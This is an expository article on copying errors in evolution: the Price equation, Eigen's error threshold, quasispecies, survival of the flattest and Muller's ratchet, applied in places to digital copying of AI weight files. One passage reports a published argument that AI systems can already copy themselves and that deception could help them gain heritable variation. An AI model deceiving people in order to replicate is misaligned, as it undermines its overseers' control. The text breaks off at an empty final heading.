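# Near-perfect digital copying and the theory of error thresholds

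## What copying errors do in a population under selection

Living things evolve by passing on copies of their genetic material, such as a bacterium's DNA or a virus's RNA, and sometimes a copy differs from the original. Most of these differences are harmful or have no effect, but a few are useful, and without them natural selection would eventually run out of variation to act on. Evolutionary theory therefore treats copying errors as both damage and a source of variation, and a good deal of mathematics deals with how much error a population can tolerate. That mathematics was developed for genes and viruses, which are always copied with some errors, whereas a machine can copy computer files with practically none.

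A *replicator* is anything whose copies can themselves be copied. The term goes back to the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull, and it is not specific to DNA. A replicator's *genotype* is the information it passes on, and its *phenotype* is what that information does or builds. *Fitness* is the average number of copies a replicator leaves in the next generation, counting only copies that can reproduce.

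An experiment with bare RNA illustrates these terms. As Lewontin (1970) recounts in *The Units of Selection*, Spiegelman and colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made more RNA, with occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the mistaken copies replicated faster than the original. When the mixture included a substance that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and one mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. The sequence of bases is the genotype, and the speed of copying is part of the phenotype. The mutant has higher fitness than the original only when the substance is present.

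The per-symbol error rate, u, is the probability that one symbol of the genotype (a base of DNA, a byte of a file) is copied incorrectly, and q = 1 − u is the copying fidelity. Multiplying u by the length L of the genotype gives U = uL, the expected number of errors in one copy of the whole genotype. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a rate for DNA of about 10⁻⁸ errors per base per generation. At that rate, a genotype of a hundred million bases averages one error per copy, while a genotype of a thousand bases averages one error per hundred thousand copies. Length matters as much as accuracy, which is the starting point for Eigen's error threshold, the error rate above which selection can no longer keep the fittest sequence in the population.

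### The conditions for natural selection

Evolution by natural selection requires multiplication, heredity and variation. Replicators must produce more of their kind, and the offspring must resemble their parents, but not exactly. Freitas and Merkle give this list in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), following the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, and add that the inherited differences must affect survival or reproduction. Lewontin, in his better-known version, assumes reproduction and states three principles: individuals vary, the variants differ in fitness, and fitness is heritable. He specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so the principles apply to molecules and cells as well as to whole organisms.

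Evolution by natural selection requires a heritable trait but not heritable fitness. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines a population in which tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height stops affecting reproduction in that generation.

More faithful copying strengthens heredity but reduces variation. Yudkowsky's example of low fidelity is the corporation, which competes and occasionally spins off companies that do not much resemble it. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection can never build on more than four generations of earlier selection. DNA keeps its content long enough for a gene with a 3 percent advantage to spread through a population over 768 generations, after which a second gene that depends on the first can arise.

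If copying is perfect, every copy matches its parent, and the population contains only the types it began with. Freitas and Merkle call such replicators "units of selection", as opposed to units of evolution. Evolution by natural selection therefore needs copying that is very accurate but not perfect, as Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine*. Living cells come close to this by correcting their copying errors. According to the figures Boudry and Friederich cite, the raw copying of DNA gets about one nucleotide in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair cut that rate at least a hundredfold.

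For Godfrey-Smith, copying is good enough when parents and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Any fixed degree of resemblance short of 100 percent will therefore pass this test in some populations and fail it in others.

### The Price equation

George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, found a formula that splits evolutionary change into the part due to selection and the part due to everything else. Let z be any measurable trait, w the fitness of each parent, W the mean fitness of the population, and Δz the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Then

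change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w Δz) / W

The first term is the covariance of the trait with fitness, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

Offspring have trait value z + Δz, and fitter parents contribute more of them, so the mean among the offspring is E(w(z + Δz)) / W. Subtracting the parents' mean, E(z), leaves two terms. The first, E(wz)/W − E(z), is the covariance divided by W, and the second is E(wΔz)/W. The derivation does not depend on genes or on any particular law of inheritance.

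Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that Price also expressed the covariance as the slope of fitness on the trait (how much fitness changes, on a best-fit line, per unit of the trait) multiplied by the variance of the trait. If either is zero, selection has no effect. Selection therefore cannot change a trait that everyone in the population has in the same amount, however much that trait matters for survival.

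The equation becomes simpler when the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, and with perfect copying the second term is zero. Mean fitness then rises by Var(w)/W in each generation, as Harris (2026) shows in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. This is a version of R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection".

Suppose a population has 100 replicators, 90 with fitness 1 and 10 with fitness 1.1, and every copy is perfect. Mean fitness is (90 × 1 + 10 × 1.1)/100 = 1.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0009, so the equation gives a gain of 0.0009/1.01, or about 0.00089. Counting the copies gives the same result. The 90 leave 90 copies and the 10 leave 11 on average, so the fitter type makes up 11 of 101, or 10.89 percent, and the new mean fitness is about 1.0109.

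The gains grow for about 23 generations, because the variance rises until the two types are equally common. After 72 generations the fitter type makes up more than 99 percent of the population, so almost no variance is left and mean fitness levels off as it approaches 1.1. It cannot pass 1.1, because no replicator with a higher fitness was present at the start. This agrees with Harris's general result that, without mutation, mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original genotypes remain.

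Even that limited improvement may be slow. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) prove that adaptation can take arbitrarily long in a population whose inherited behaviours never change, if the best behaviour starts out rare enough. In the example, a fitter type that started as one in a million would need about 145 generations to reach half the population.

### Decay and supply

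Selection alone makes a population more uniform, which reduces the variance it can act on. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) makes this point about both living populations and AI models, and adds that in nature, mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of genetic material between individuals) restore the differences. Copying errors are one form of mutation, and the Price equation separates their effects on the mean from their effects on the variance.

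The second term gives the effect of copying errors on the mean. Suppose one in a hundred copies of the fitter type in the example is the ordinary type instead. Each error lowers fitness by 0.1, which reduces the population's mean fitness by about 0.00011, roughly an eighth of what selection gains in that generation. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes this decay as a loss of inherited information. Selection adds information about the environment, imperfect transmission removes it, and a population settles where the two rates are equal. In a finite population without recombination, the losses can also become irreversible through a process called Muller's ratchet.

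The effect on the mean is usually negative because a working genotype has many ways to break and few to get better. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) gives an unusually clean example. At Hintze's prompting, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a 1,791-byte program that trains a small language model (a neural network that predicts text) to write out the program again, so the small model's mistakes become copying errors. Over three generations of 20 copies each, 14, 15 and 14 copies were exact. The other 17 contained errors, so U was at least 0.28, and every one of those errors was lethal. One of them garbled the name of the file in which the program had to save its offspring.

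A program of that kind is an extreme case because almost all of it is working code. When Hintze padded it with comments, which the program copies but never runs, a copying error in a comment changed "ever" to "evs." and did no harm. All 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. The errors were therefore heritable, but nearly all of them were fatal before they could be inherited.

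The effect on variance is easier to miss because it may not appear in the second term. Frank distinguishes biased changes in transmission, which push a trait in one direction, from unbiased ones, which scatter offspring evenly around their parents. Unbiased errors leave the mean unchanged but increase the variance, which enters the first term of the equation one generation later.

Once selection has finished, all 100 replicators have fitness 1.1 and the variance is zero. If a copying error then produces one replicator with fitness 1.2, the variance rises to about 0.0001 and selection can act again. If the faulty copy has fitness 1.0 instead, the variance rises by the same amount, but selection can only remove that copy and return mean fitness to 1.1. Variance therefore leads to adaptation only if some variants are fitter than anything already present.

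Beneficial copying errors are rare, and most die out by chance while few copies carry them. Yudkowsky gives the standard approximation that a beneficial mutation's probability of spreading through the whole population is about twice its advantage, or 6 percent for an advantage of 3 percent. Adaptation by copying error therefore needs a steady supply of errors, most of which will be useless or harmful.

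The Price equation cannot determine how these effects add up over many generations. It is an identity, true by definition of any two successive populations, and it tracks only averages. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that applying it repeatedly to predict later generations requires knowing the full distribution of types. Finding the error rate at which decay outpaces selection requires a model of how errors arise and what they do.

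### Undirected and directed variation

Copying errors are *undirected* variation, which means they arise regardless of whether they help. Helpful and harmful errors need not be equally common. In Hintze's unpadded program, every error was harmful. *Directed* variation is inherited change made for a purpose, as when an engineer rewrites a program, a training process adjusts a model to improve its score, or an AI system edits its own code.

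Some authors count randomness among the conditions for natural selection. Godfrey-Smith leaves it out because selection can also act on directed variation, although selection then explains less of the result. The distinction may matter a great deal for AI. Harris contrasts DNA mutations, which are small, random and roughly reversible, with AI systems that design their successors and may produce something quite unlike themselves in a single generation. Boudry and Friederich are unsure whether copying errors or deliberate changes by designers would supply most of the variation among AI systems.

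In the Price equation, copying errors and an engineer's improvements fall under the same term. Frank's later article, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), emphasizes that this second term covers every possible cause of change that the selection term leaves out. Perfect copying therefore reduces the second term to zero only if nothing else makes offspring differ from their parents.

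A weight file holds the numbers that, together with the program that runs them, make up a trained AI model. Because those numbers are stored as a finite string of bits, a computer can copy every bit and compare the copy with the original.

Hintze concludes from this that a language model which replicates by copying its own file does not evolve, because evolution requires variation. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems can already copy themselves and that deception could help them gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry thinks they overstate how near a dangerous Darwinian regime is. Part of that dispute depends on whether adaptation, decay, or both end in a lineage of replicators when u, and with it U, falls to zero.

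## Eigen's error threshold

While studying the origin of life, Manfred Eigen developed the model of copying errors that the Price equation lacks. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971), he asked how the first self-copying molecules could have built up genetic information. Chance assembly could not explain it, because a chain of 100 amino acids, the length of a small protein subunit, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, while a thick protein soup filling all the oceans would hold only about 10⁴² molecules.

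The information must therefore have accumulated in steps, with each improved sequence as the starting point for the next. That works only if selection can keep an improved sequence in the population despite continual copying errors. Eigen asked how long such a sequence can be if copying gets each symbol right with probability q.

### The replication–mutation equations

Take every possible sequence of length L. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that has sequence i, wᵢ the fitness of that sequence, and Qᵢⱼ the probability that a copy of sequence j turns out to be sequence i. With W again standing for mean fitness, the share of sequence i in the next generation is

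xᵢ′ = (Qᵢ₁w₁x₁ + Qᵢ₂w₂x₂ + …) / W

Each sequence j produces copies in proportion to its share and its fitness, and a fraction Qᵢⱼ of those copies has sequence i. Dividing by the mean fitness turns the totals back into shares. The population is infinitely large, so chance has no effect. Eigen wrote the model in continuous time, but both versions have the same equilibrium, as Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) note in *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*.

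The usual assumption is that each symbol is miscopied independently, with the same probability u. In a two-symbol alphabet, the probability of errors at d particular positions and nowhere else is then q^(L−d) × u^d. Setting d to zero gives the probability of a perfect copy, Q = q^L, which Eigen called the quality factor. For small u, Q is close to e^(−U), with U = uL as before.

The products Qᵢⱼwⱼ form a matrix, or square table of numbers. Multiplying the list of shares by this matrix and dividing by W gives the next generation's shares. The population is at equilibrium when the matrix scales the list without changing its proportions. Such a list is called an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If copying errors can eventually turn any sequence into any other, exactly one eigenvector has only positive entries. Every starting population converges on this "leading" eigenvector,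 whose eigenvalue is the largest and equals the mean fitness at equilibrium.

Eigen and Peter Schuster later named this equilibrium the *quasispecies*. Their 1977 definition, quoted in Altenberg's *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* (2019), describes a distribution of closely related sequences "dominated by one or several (degenerate) master copies". A cloud of mutants surrounds the master sequence. Schuster's *Evolution and Quasispecies* explains that a mutant is more common the fewer errors separate it from the master and the closer its fitness is to the master's. Population geneticists had long studied the same kind of equilibrium as mutation–selection balance. Wilke's *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (2005) shows that the two theories are mathematically equivalent.

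Selection therefore does not always raise mean fitness. A population that consists only of the master sequence must become less fit on average as mutants appear. Burch and Chao seem to have observed this decline in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. When they isolated an unusually fit virus and let it multiply under unchanged conditions, the fitness of its descendants fell back to the level of the culture it came from. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann accept this as support for the theory in *Quasispecies Made Simple* (2005), but note that few studies have shown that the variation in a virus population is a quasispecies.

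### Deriving the threshold

A *fitness landscape* assigns a fitness to every possible sequence. In the *single-peak landscape*, one master sequence has fitness σ and every other sequence has fitness 1. If the master makes up a share x of the population, mean fitness is σx + (1 − x), which equals 1 + (σ − 1)x. The master produces copies in proportion to σx, and a fraction Q of them are correct. Leaving out the rare errors that turn a mutant back into the master, its share in the next generation is

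x′ = σQx / (1 + (σ − 1)x)

At equilibrium x′ equals x, so 1 + (σ − 1)x = σQ, and therefore

x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

The master sequence's share is positive only if σQ is greater than 1, where σQ is the average number of correct copies that one master leaves and 1 is the number of copies that each competitor leaves. The master can therefore persist only if it leaves more copies than a competitor does, not counting its faulty ones.

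Since Q = q^L, the master's share reaches zero when q^L = 1/σ. Taking logarithms and using the fact that −ln q is almost equal to u when u is small gives the maximum length:

L_max ≈ ln σ / u

The same condition in terms of errors per copy is U < ln σ.

Suppose the master is ten times as fit as its competitors (σ = 10). The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with one error per thousand symbols (u = 10⁻³), selection can maintain about 2,300 symbols. With one error per ten thousand (u = 10⁻⁴), it can maintain ten times as many, about 23,000. Making the master ten times fitter (σ = 100) only doubles the maximum length, because the length depends on the logarithm of σ. Eigen concluded that accuracy per symbol has to improve as the information in a genotype grows.

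As the master sequence gets longer, it becomes rare well before it disappears. At u = 10⁻³ and σ = 10, a master of 1,000 symbols makes up about 30 percent of the population. In a population of 1,000, that is 297 masters, which make 2,970 copies, about 1,090 of them correct. The other 703 replicators make 703 copies, so correct copies of the master are again about 30 percent of the roughly 3,670 total. A master of 2,000 symbols makes up only 4 percent of the population, and one of 2,400 symbols cannot persist.

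Exact calculations agree well with this shortcut. For σ = 10 and 100 binary symbols, the shortcut puts the threshold at an error rate of about 0.023, and Bratus and colleagues show that the computed equilibrium changes abruptly very close to that value. In a harder case from Schuster, with only 20 symbols and a master just 1.1 times as fit as the rest, the shortcut gives 0.00475 and the full calculation gives 0.00507.

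Above the threshold, every possible sequence is about equally common in the computed equilibrium. Eigen and Schuster called this collapse the *error catastrophe*. No real population could reach such an equilibrium. The smallest viroids, which are infectious RNA molecules, have about 200 nucleotides and therefore about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences, whereas the largest laboratory populations contain about 10¹⁵ molecules. A real population would instead wander through the possible sequences without settling around any of them.

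### Eigen's paradox

Schuster also lists how accurately different replicators copy themselves. The table pairs each error rate with the maximum length the formula gives for σ = 10.

| Kind of copying | Errors per nucleotide | Maximum length if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| RNA without enzymes | about 1 in 100 | about 230 |
| RNA viruses with one copying enzyme and no proofreading | 1 in 10,000 at best | about 23,000 |
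| DNA with repair during copying | about 1 in 10⁸ | about 230 million |
| Bacterial DNA with further repair afterwards | 1 in 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 2.3 to 23 billion |

Bacteria are far below their threshold, with roughly one mutation per 300 cell divisions. Simple RNA viruses are much closer, since they average about one error per copy of the genome. At that rate, the condition U < ln σ requires the master sequence to be more than 2.7 times as fit as the average of its competitors.

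Before there were enzymes, copying could maintain a few hundred nucleotides at most (first row of the table). This is a difficulty for theories of the origin of life, because coding for a protein of 100 amino acids takes 300 nucleotides, and accurate copying in living cells requires many proteins. A longer genotype therefore needed more accurate copying, which itself required a longer genotype. This is Eigen's paradox, which Hogeweg (2025) describes as a catch-22 in *Prebiotic evolution*.

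Eigen and Schuster proposed the *hypercycle* as a way around the paradox. In a hypercycle, several short replicators form a closed loop, and each helps to copy the next. Each member can stay below its own error threshold while the loop holds more information than any single member. However, selection favours a molecule for receiving help but not for giving it, so parasites that only receive help can invade. Simulations in which molecules interact only with their neighbours produce rotating spiral waves that resist strong parasites. Even so, Hogeweg concludes that hypercycles do not solve the paradox, because their stability is limited once the molecules can mutate.

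Another possibility is that better copying needs less information than the paradox assumes. Some RNA molecules act as enzymes without any protein. Hogeweg points to experiments by Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), who used an RNA enzyme to copy the hammerhead, a small RNA that cuts other RNA. An earlier version of the copying enzyme had an error rate above the threshold, and the hammerhead sequences diverged towards randomness. A later version, which the researchers had selected for accuracy as well as yield, maintained the hammerhead through continued evolution. The hammerhead became easier to copy but lost a little of its cutting ability. The experiments show both sides of the threshold in a real chemical system, but they do not explain how the copying enzyme could have arisen without experimenters to select it.

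### Losing the master sequence without dying out

The equations track only shares of the population, which always add up to one, so the "catastrophe" they describe is not extinction. Wilke calls this soft selection, meaning that the population size stays constant however low its mean fitness falls. Under hard selection, the population shrinks when fitness is too low, and too many harmful mutations can drive it extinct.

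Bull and colleagues separate the two outcomes with a two-genotype model. Genotype A leaves 3 offspring and genotype B leaves 2. Faulty copies of A become B, and faulty copies of B die. A is twice as sensitive to mutation, so when B loses a fraction m of its offspring to errors, A loses 2m. The number of correct copies per parent is therefore 3(1 − 2m) for A and 2(1 − m) for B.

At m = 0.25 both numbers equal 1.5. Beyond that point B outcompetes A, and A disappears in an error catastrophe while the population keeps growing. The population begins to die out only when m passes 0.5 and B leaves less than one correct copy of itself. If B had fitness 1.2 instead of 2, the whole population would begin to die out at m = 0.33, before reaching the error threshold at 0.375. The order can change because the error threshold depends on how the genotypes compare with one another, while extinction depends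 on whether any of them can replace itself.

This distinction matters for antiviral drugs such as ribavirin, which can act by raising a virus's mutation rate. Researchers often call the resulting extinction an error catastrophe, but Wilke rejects that description, as do Bull and colleagues. A virus that dies out because its offspring carry lethal mutations has not been outcompeted by a more robust genotype.

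The article *Lethal Mutagenesis, Error Thresholds, and the Fight Against Viruses* offers a partial reply, arguing that the host's defences select strongly against most viral mutants, so a virus population that has passed the error threshold will very probably go extinct as well. That may be true of viruses, but it adds an assumption about the environment that Eigen's equations do not contain. Without that assumption, passing the threshold implies only the loss of the master sequence.

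### How the threshold depends on the landscape

The single-peak landscape is unrealistic because the first error reduces fitness from σ to 1 and any additional errors do not reduce it further. *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen's evolutionary matrices* (2014) attributes the landscape's fame to its simplicity rather than to any biological relevance.

The errors that don't reduce fitness also produce the threshold. In Bull and colleagues' terms, the mutants form one large *neutral network*, a set of sequences with the same fitness that errors can turn into one another. Faulty copies of the master leave the peak, but almost every faulty copy of a mutant is another mutant, so the mutants as a group lose nothing to error. Comparing σQ correct copies per master with one copy per mutant gives Eigen's condition again.

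Other landscapes may have no sharp transition. In a *multiplicative* landscape, each additional error reduces fitness by the same percentage, and in an *additive* landscape, by the same amount. Schuster finds that neither has a threshold, and the population spreads out smoothly as the error rate rises. Bratus and colleagues warn that the formula ln σ / u holds only for the single peak, so maximum length may not be inversely proportional to the error rate on other landscapes.

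Wilke objects that the single-peak landscape leaves out lethal mutations. Because every mutant in it can reproduce, the mutants outcompete the master sequence through their numbers once the error rate is high enough. Dead mutants cannot compete, so in an infinite population a few master sequences should always survive among them. Wilke cites a proof by Wagner and Krall that an error threshold exists only if no genotype is lethal. Viruses do have lethal mutations, so Wilke concludes that they cannot experience an error threshold in Eigen's sense.

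Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, reply that the proof applies to a special case. Wagner and Krall arranged genotypes in a single chain and allowed each to mutate only into its neighbour. Real sequences can change at any position, and at several at once. Takeuchi and Hogeweg modelled sequences of 50 binary symbols in which each error reduced fitness by 1 percent. Without lethal mutants, the population spread out gradually, as expected for a multiplicative landscape. When they made a random 95 percent of sequences lethal, a sharp threshold appeared. They obtained the same result in finite populations.

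They calculate that lethal mutations remove the threshold only when almost all mutants are inviable. For a sequence of 50 symbols with this weak selection, fewer than about 2 percent of mutants would have to be viable, which is about one viable neighbour for the master. This refutes the general claim that lethal mutations abolish the threshold, but not Wilke's broader point that the threshold's existence and position depend on the landscape.

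Schuster defends the threshold on different grounds. Real fitness values are irregular, because a single change in an RNA sequence may not affect its folded structure or may alter it completely. When Schuster assigned fitness values at random within a wide band, the threshold reappeared, although the transition became more gradual as the band widened. The multiplicative and additive landscapes may therefore be exceptions. It remains uncertain how sharp the transition is in nature, because nobody has measured a complete landscape for a genotype of realistic length. The sharpness may matter less than the population's spread away from the fittest sequence, which Takeuchi and Hogeweg found occurs even without a threshold, at error rates far below that of random copying.

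A population can also lose its master sequence and keep a working molecule, because many RNA sequences fold into the same structure. *Chance and Necessity in Evolution* distinguishes a genotypic threshold, above which the sequence is lost, from a phenotypic one, above which the structure or function is lost.

### Finite populations

Eigen's equations assume an infinite population. In a finite one, chance will eventually eliminate the master sequence even when the error rate is below the threshold, unless back mutation recreates it. The expected time to loss grows by several orders of magnitude once the error rate falls below the threshold, according to *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011). The slow loss of the best genotypes below the threshold is Muller's ratchet. Unlike the error threshold, the ratchet disappears in an infinite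 population.

*Quasispecies distribution of Eigen model* reports that a finite population may reach the error threshold at a lower error rate than an infinite one, though Wilke describes the threshold's dependence on population size as weak.

The product of population size and mutation rate determines whether the quasispecies concept is useful. If the product is much greater than one, new mutants arise in every generation and a finite population behaves much like an infinite one, with a slightly blurred threshold. If it is much smaller than one, each mutation either spreads through the whole population or disappears before the next one occurs. Bull and colleagues point out that such a population has a single prevailing type, which changes from time to time, rather than a cloud of mutants. How well it retains fit genotypes depends mainly on its size.

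### Survival of the flattest

Because copying errors link each genotype to its mutants, selection at high error rates acts on the average fitness of the whole group. A slower replicator can then outcompete a faster one if mutations harm it less. In a fitness landscape, the slower type sits on a low, broad hill and the faster type on a tall, narrow peak.

Suppose type A has fitness 3 and every copying error kills it, while type B has fitness 2 and half of all errors do it no harm. With an average of U errors per copy, A leaves 3e^(−U) working copies and B leaves 2e^(−U/2). A leaves more than B at U = 0.5 (1.82 against 1.56), but fewer at U = 1 (1.10 against 1.21). The two are equal at U = 0.81.

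In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues (2001) tested this prediction with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, in environments that were identical except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

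The researchers then made the two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the winner changed from the faster replicator to the slower one as the mutation rate rose. The team called this effect *survival of the flattest* because the slower genotypes were on flatter parts of the landscape, where mutations did less damage.

The 12 pairs were those with the largest differences in speed, so the result is a demanding test of the prediction but not an estimate of how often the effect occurs. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas later found the effect even in populations of 250 digital organisms, and population size hardly affected the mutation rate at which the winner changed. As of 2005, Wilke knew of no experiment that had shown such effects unequivocally in RNA viruses, where strong selection for a particular mutant, such as one that resists a drug,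 can hide them.

### The limit of perfect copying

When q = 1, every copy is correct, so Q = 1 and the master's equilibrium share, (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1), is 1. The mutant cloud vanishes, and the fittest sequence present takes over completely, in line with Harris's result for populations without mutation. Two equally fit sequences can coexist because neither has a selective advantage.

As u approaches zero, ln σ / u grows without limit, so any advantage, however small, is enough to maintain a sequence of any length. With one error per thousand symbols, by contrast, a master 1 percent fitter than its competitors could maintain only about 10 symbols. When copying is very accurate but not perfect, the relevant quantity is still U, so a long weight file needs a lower error rate per symbol than a short one.

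The objections about landscapes do not affect this limit, because it doesn't matter whether mutants are lethal, neutral or only slightly harmful if copying never produces them. Robustness to copying errors also gives no advantage. In the example above, type A beats type B by 3 to 2 when U is zero, so perfect copying favours the fastest replicator even if a single error would destroy it.

The equations with q = 1 describe only how selection sorts the sequences already present. Eigen observed that selection in such a population can act on at most as many sequences as there are members, and that once the fittest has taken over, the system "could not evolve further". Equilibrium models that include errors are still a poor guide to how populations discover fitter sequences because, as Bull and colleagues note, they treat mutation only as damage and leave out its role in finding new fitness peaks.

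Eigen concluded that copying is best for continued evolution when it is just accurate enough to keep the master sequence, because more errors give selection more mutants to choose from. He also saw a tradeoff, since less accurate copying speeds up the search for improvements, but more accurate copying allows longer sequences, which can hold more information and may prove more useful in the end.

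## Mutation–selection balance and Muller's ratchet

A population below Eigen's threshold keeps its fittest sequence, but it still carries harmful mutations, because copying adds new ones in every generation and selection takes time to remove them. The resulting loss of mean fitness, relative to a mutation-free population, is the *mutation load*. The load settles at a constant level in an infinite population, but in a finite population without recombination, chance can permanently eliminate the best genotypes, and the load then grows step by step.

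### The balance between mutation and selection

The standard model comes from John Haigh's 1978 work, and *How often does the ratchet click?* (Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2007) sets it out in full. In the model, N individuals reproduce asexually, and each harmful mutation multiplies fitness by 1 − s, so an individual with k mutations has fitness (1 − s)^k. If s is 0.01, each mutation reduces fitness by 1 percent.

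Each copy picks up U new harmful mutations on average. U excludes harmless errors, and the model has no beneficial mutations. The number of new harmful mutations follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, independent events, so a fraction e^(−U) of copies pick up none.

Let x₀ be the share of the population with no mutations. These individuals have fitness 1, and only their error-free copies stay in the class. With W again standing for mean fitness, the share in the next generation is

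x₀′ = x₀e^(−U) / W

At equilibrium the share stays the same, so W = e^(−U), and the load is 1 − e^(−U).

The selection coefficient s does not appear in this result. J. B. S. Haldane found in 1937 that the load hardly depends on how harmful the mutations are. With U = 0.1, the load is 9.5 percent whether each mutation reduces fitness by a tenth or a thousandth.

Suppose the number of mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ, and each mutation reduces fitness by a fraction s. Selection multiplies the mean by 1 − s, and copying then adds an average of U new mutations. The mean stops changing when θ(1 − s) + U = θ, which gives θ = U/s. Milder mutations do less damage but stay in the population longer, so an average individual carries more of them. With U/s mutations each reducing fitness by about s, the total reduction is about U whatever s is.

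In a Poisson distribution with mean U/s, a fraction e^(−U/s) of individuals have no mutations. The mutation-free class therefore has about N e^(−U/s) members.

That fraction is never zero, which fits the earlier finding that multiplicative landscapes have no error threshold. *Loss of least-loaded class in asexual populations due to drift and epistasis* (2008) notes that an infinite population on such a landscape never loses its best class. But the fraction can be far too small for any real population to include a mutation-free individual. Lynch, Burger and colleagues (1993), in *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations*, take U = 1 and s = 0.025 as typical values, which give a mutation-free fraction of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

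### How the ratchet turns

In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller argued that an asexual population contains "a kind of ratchet mechanism" (quoted in *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*). No line in such a population can ever carry fewer mutations than the least mutated line carries now. Joseph Felsenstein named the process Muller's ratchet in 1974.

In a population of 100,000 with s = 0.01 and U = 0.1, the average individual has ten mutations, and the mutation-free class has 100,000 × e^(−10), or about five, members. Each of the five leaves one mutation-free copy on average, because its advantage over the rest of the population exactly makes up for its faulty copies, but the actual number varies by chance. If nothing else changes, a class of five has about an even chance of disappearing within 13 generations.

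When the mutation-free class shrinks, the population's mean fitness falls. The remaining mutation-free individuals then have a larger relative advantage, so selection tends to restore the class. *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2012) shows that this correction is delayed because mean fitness takes time to respond to the shortage.

Once the class with the fewest mutations has disappeared, copying can restore it only through a back mutation, because otherwise every descendant has at least as many mutations as its parent. A back mutation would have to restore the correct symbol at a mutated site, and in a long genotype a new error is much more likely to occur elsewhere.

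Recombination could rebuild the class easily. If one parent has a mutation near the start of its genotype and the other has one near the end, an offspring that inherits the start from the second parent and the end from the first has neither mutation.

Without recombination, individuals with one mutation are now the best in the population. There are about 45 of them, since the one-mutation class was U/s times as large as the mutation-free class. Their number falls towards five as the distribution shifts. Haigh estimated that it comes within 60 percent of five after ln(U/s)/s generations, which is about 230 here. If this class also disappears, individuals with two mutations become the best.

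Each such loss is a *click* of the ratchet and eventually lowers the population's mean fitness by another 1 percent. Nothing in the model counteracts the accumulated decline, because selection depends only on individuals' fitness relative to one another.

### The speed of the ratchet

Etheridge and colleagues knew of no exact formula for the rate of clicking, even in this simple model, but they derived a rule of thumb. It uses the quantity

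γ = U / (s ln(NU))

When γ is above 1, clicks are very frequent. Between 0.5 and 1, the average number of generations between clicks is roughly proportional to the size of the best class. Below 0.5, clicks become exponentially rare. The table applies the rule to a population of 100,000 with s = 0.01.

| U | Mutation load | Average mutations per individual | Size of best class | γ | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
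| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 | about 5 | 1.09 | very frequent |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 5 | about 670 | 0.59 | occasional |
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 2 | about 13,500 | 0.26 | exponentially rare |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1 | about 37,000 | 0.14 | exponentially rare |

Cutting U from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the best class about 8,000 times larger. With U still at 0.1, the population would have to grow from 100,000 to about 810 million to get the same result. The best class grows in proportion to the population but exponentially as U falls, so better copying protects far more than a larger population does.

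When the ratchet is slow, its click rate falls exponentially with the size of the best class multiplied by s, according to *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations* (2013). That product is about 0.05 in the first row of the table and 370 in the last. At U = 0.01, the ratchet therefore clicks too rarely for anyone to expect to see it.

*Muller's ratchet clicks in finite time* (2013) proves that the ratchet will eventually click in any finite population if U is greater than zero. This can happen, for example, if all N individuals pick up a mutation in the same generation, which has probability (1 − e^(−U))^N. For the last row of the table, that probability is about 10^(−200,000), which is still not zero. *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* (2026) accordingly describes the state between clicks as a "quasi-balance".

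In the slow regime, the time since the last click also does not help predict when the next will come. Igelbrink, Smadi and Wakolbinger (2025) proved this in *The tournament ratchet's clicktime process, and metastability in a Moran model* for a version in which selection depends only on which of two individuals has fewer mutations, not on how many fewer. They showed that the click times approach a Poisson process as the population grows.

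All these results assume that every mutation does the same proportional damage. If each additional mutation does more harm than the one before, the ratchet slows down as mutations accumulate.

### The ratchet and the error threshold

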